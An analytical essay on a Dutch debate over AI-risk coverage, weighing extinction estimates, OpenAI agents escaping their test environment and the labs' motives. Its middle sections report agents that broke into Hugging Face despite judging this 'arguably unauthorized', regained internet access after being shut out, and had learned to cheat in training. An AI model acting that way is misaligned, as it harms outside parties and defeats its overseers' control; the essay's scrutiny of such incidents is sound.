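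They suspected that the specific prediction was an Anthropic employee's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, and objected that nobody could find a basis for it. EenVandaag's *Verliezen we de controle over AI?* (2026) traced the figure to colleagues of Jacob Coxon, who replied to his announcement on X that he was resigning from Anthropic by saying there was a more than 10% chance that AI could exterminate all people within ten years. EenVandaag reported no reasoning behind the number. Five days later, Kuitenbrouwer (2026) repeated it without a source in *Stop de persen*, a light-hearted column about whether AI was affecting the punctuation in Prime Minister Rob Jetten's tweets.

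The number is a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly someone believes something. It can show how worried a person is and help with decisions, since a 10% risk of extinction would justify much more caution than a 0.01% risk. But it is not a measurement, and it is very hard to check. A weather forecaster who often says "10%" should see rain on about a tenth of those days, but humanity gets only one trial. If people survive the next ten years, someone who put the risk of extinction in that period at 10% gave survival a 90% chance, and someone who put it at 0.1% gave survival a 99.9% chance, so the result would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.11.

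The specialists are wrong if they mean that nobody has ever derived such a number. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in six steps, each assuming the ones before it:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
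- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use (40%).
- Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these give about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. A critic can see exactly which step to dispute, but the result is still not a measurement, because each of the six steps is a judgement.

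A survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), shows how uncertain these numbers are. One group estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and their median was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this happens because people cannot control AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first and so cannot be more likely, which suggests that the wording probably influenced the answers. Still, neither median is close to zero, and most of these researchers did not work at a frontier lab.

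It was fair for Klöpping to tell viewers that some scientists make specific predictions, since Geoffrey Hinton does. A careful presenter would also have said whose prediction it was, what period it covered and that it was an opinion. Sceptics' claims need the same context, because calling the risk negligible is also a subjective estimate of probability.

Jarno Duursma, the AI expert EenVandaag interviewed, found the worries justified, especially those about hacking and biological weapons. But he thought "exterminate" was far too big a word and a bit of scaremongering.

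### Panic, escape and the off switch

The specialists also object to the word "panic". They argue that people feel panic in the heart, lungs or belly, so software without a body cannot have it. Van Oostendorp (2026), in *Kunnen bots in paniek raken?*, replied that this depends on how one defines panic, and that the specialists give no argument for their definition. He agrees that nobody has proved that bots feel panic. But people have always talked about machines this way, saying for instance that a lawnmower "doesn't feel like it" today, and he thinks it is very hard to explain what the agents did without such images.

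Van Oostendorp concedes that people may take the image too literally when the machine is an AI. The specialists give two examples of this. In the 1940s, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attributed emotions to moving geometric shapes in a film. In the 1960s, users saw something human in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot.

None of this shows that AI is harmless, because something without feelings can still do harm, as a virus does. OpenAI published an excerpt from an agent's written reasoning that describes the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then returns to the goal of solving the task. The attack affected Hugging Face the same way whether or not the agent felt anything. The specialists' claim that AI has no intention is more relevant, because the argument about loss of control requires a system that keeps pursuing a result when something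 is in its way. These agents did that for days, whether or not it counts as intention.

"Panic" is still a poor choice, because it suggests that the agents were afraid of people. According to OpenAI, the model had been rewarded during training for complicated forms of cheating, and it rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Someone who thinks the agents were frightened will look for the wrong remedy. Better scoring and an acceptable way to abandon a task would address these causes.

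The specialists ask whether the models really escaped or whether OpenAI lacked good monitoring. Both are true in a sense, since the agents got out of their test environment and OpenAI was slow to notice. The specialists add that agents always depend on ordinary infrastructure, such as a network connection, which people can control and close. They are right, and OpenAI did stop the agents, but being able to switch a system off helps only if someone knows when to do it. After OpenAI's staff closed one route on 5 July, the agents had internet access and a new message board within three days, and eleven more days passed before the alert.

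Two days after the letter appeared, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This response supports the specialists, since people regained control and then built a faster way to stop a job. The incident also weakens their reassurance, because isolation had failed again two months after the Hugging Face incident, at a company that was looking for this problem.

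OpenAI also had the advantage of running the models on computers it controlled. It expects freely downloadable models to reach similar abilities soon, and nobody can switch off every copy of those.

The specialists have a stronger argument when they say that a 10% chance of extinction does not follow from a hack. The incident is good evidence that agents can work around their makers' controls, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could defeat everyone who would try to stop them.

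They also argue that "smarter than humans" has no single meaning, and quote the philosopher Mary Midgley, who compared "intelligence" to general terms like "usefulness" rather than to measurable properties like temperature. This is a fair objection to a presenter who keeps repeating the phrase without saying what AI would be smarter at. They then ask whether being smarter includes holding someone's hand or kicking over a wastebasket in frustration, but these examples don't help the argument, because a system could break into a server without being able to do either.

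### Who explains AI to the Netherlands

Finally, the specialists complain that one television personality without the right expertise gets so much space, almost unchallenged, that experts lose theirs. They would also like to hear from philosophers, historians and psychologists. Van Oostendorp agrees that people who know a subject should discuss it, but says talk shows stopped being about content long ago, whatever the subject.

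Two of the sceptics who signed the letter, Ilyaz Nasrullah and Laurens Vreekamp, were on national radio within weeks of Klöpping's appearance. But a talk show at seven in the evening has a much bigger audience, and the specialists' point about contradiction is strong, because Hage can object on the podcast but is not there on *Eva*. Klöpping is not to blame for scientists' own reluctance to speak publicly, though. The specialists admit that many avoid publicity because colleagues take them less seriously for it, and that some supported the letter only anonymously.

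More expertise would not settle the matter either, because the experts disagree. In Klöpping's place, Hinton would frighten viewers more, while Van Rooij would probably reassure them about extinction.

The specialists' claim that he always had a positive story until recently is too strong. AVROTROS lists a March 2025 item about AI in warfare whose headline quotes him as saying that big technology companies want to take part in war. A month later he showed viewers how AI would take over their office jobs.

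Neither Klöpping nor Hage appears to have replied to the letter. If they did, it was probably on the podcast, where a reply could easily have attracted less attention than the letter.

### Are the labs' warnings marketing?

If the frontier labs exaggerate the danger to sell their products, a presenter who repeats their warnings is advertising for them, even if he means well. Digital strategist Ilyaz Nasrullah called the warnings "opgeklopte marketing" (puffed-up marketing) in NPO Radio 1's *Bangmakerij over AI is onterecht zegt Ilyaz Nasrullah* (2026). He thinks people overestimate what AI can do and that the danger lies in the people behind it. NPO Radio 1's *Hoe gevaarlijk is AI nou echt?* (2026) raised the same suspicion about Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who were calling for a pause while preparing to take their companies public.

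Warnings about AI risk could work as marketing, since a company that calls its model dangerous is also telling investors that the model is powerful. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, the Associated Press reported in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026).

Politics is another possible motive. NPO Radio 1's *'Onevenredig' veel aandacht voor doemscenario's AI?* noted that the American midterm elections were approaching and that Democrats wanted stricter rules, which AI companies might hope to shape by speaking first. Nasrullah called the alarm a clever way of shifting responsibility to the government, as social media companies had done. He wanted laws that make AI companies liable for what their systems do. His point would hold even if the danger were real, because a company can fear its own product and still prefer that someone else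 be responsible for it.

The best evidence against the marketing explanation is what the companies have given up. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. It put the computing cost of its new monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). A company that only wanted to seem powerful could have done so with smaller sacrifices, and without telling investors that its next product was not good enough.

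These costs were limited, because the pauses lasted only weeks and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in "AI #195" (November 2026). The Next Web reports that Anthropic had used a 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held. A sceptic will find it convenient that Amodei called for everyone to slow down not long before Anthropic's listing. But Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models eleven days after the listing, when it had already sold the shares.

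Some of the evidence does not depend on the labs' honesty. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour independently. Altman also wrote in February 2015, ten months before the founding of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Marketing is a poor explanation for the labs' warnings as a whole, though the labs may well choose the timing and tone with investors in mind.

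Nadia Benaissa of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom gives a different explanation in the group's *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026). She argues that developers are sounding the alarm because they now run a risk themselves, while the harms that others have warned about for years are already part of many people's daily lives. She is accusing the developers of selfishness, but she assumes that they are really worried.

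Neither Klöpping nor Hage appears to have said whether he considers the labs' warnings marketing. If they had suspected a sales pitch, they would probably have avoided their "too dangerous" title of April 2026. But their joke about Coke and Pepsi suggests they know OpenAI and Anthropic are selling something.

### The hosts' own interests

Klöpping and Hage also earn money from interest in AI. In early 2025 the agency DEPT, a sponsor, had a weekly one-minute segment on the podcast with its own presenters, including its head of marketing. It promised listeners advice on what their teams could do with AI today, "not in five years". DEPT has worked for Google, whose AI models the show often discusses. It is unclear whether DEPT is still a sponsor. The makers also earn money from the lectures, masterclasses and newsletter subscriptions they advertise.

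A company is more likely to book such a lecture if its directors think AI is important. Both enthusiasm and alarm can convince them of that, so these interests do not favour either one. They do conflict with the view, roughly Nasrullah's, that AI is overrated. How the hosts treat that view is therefore better evidence of their independence than how often they mention danger.

There is no sign that the sponsor kept criticism of its client off the show. The makers advertised "controversial applications" of a Google model in March 2025, around the time of DEPT's segment. The hosts could also have a reason to be polite to the AI executives they interview, if they hope to interview them again. But they also invited Marietje Schaake, who wants to restrain these companies by law.

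Klöpping's critics write that more television is good for his brand. That is probably true, but they also had books to sell. The letter's list of signatories mentions Nasrullah's book, which had come out that week, and books by Hermans and Van den Bosch due in October.
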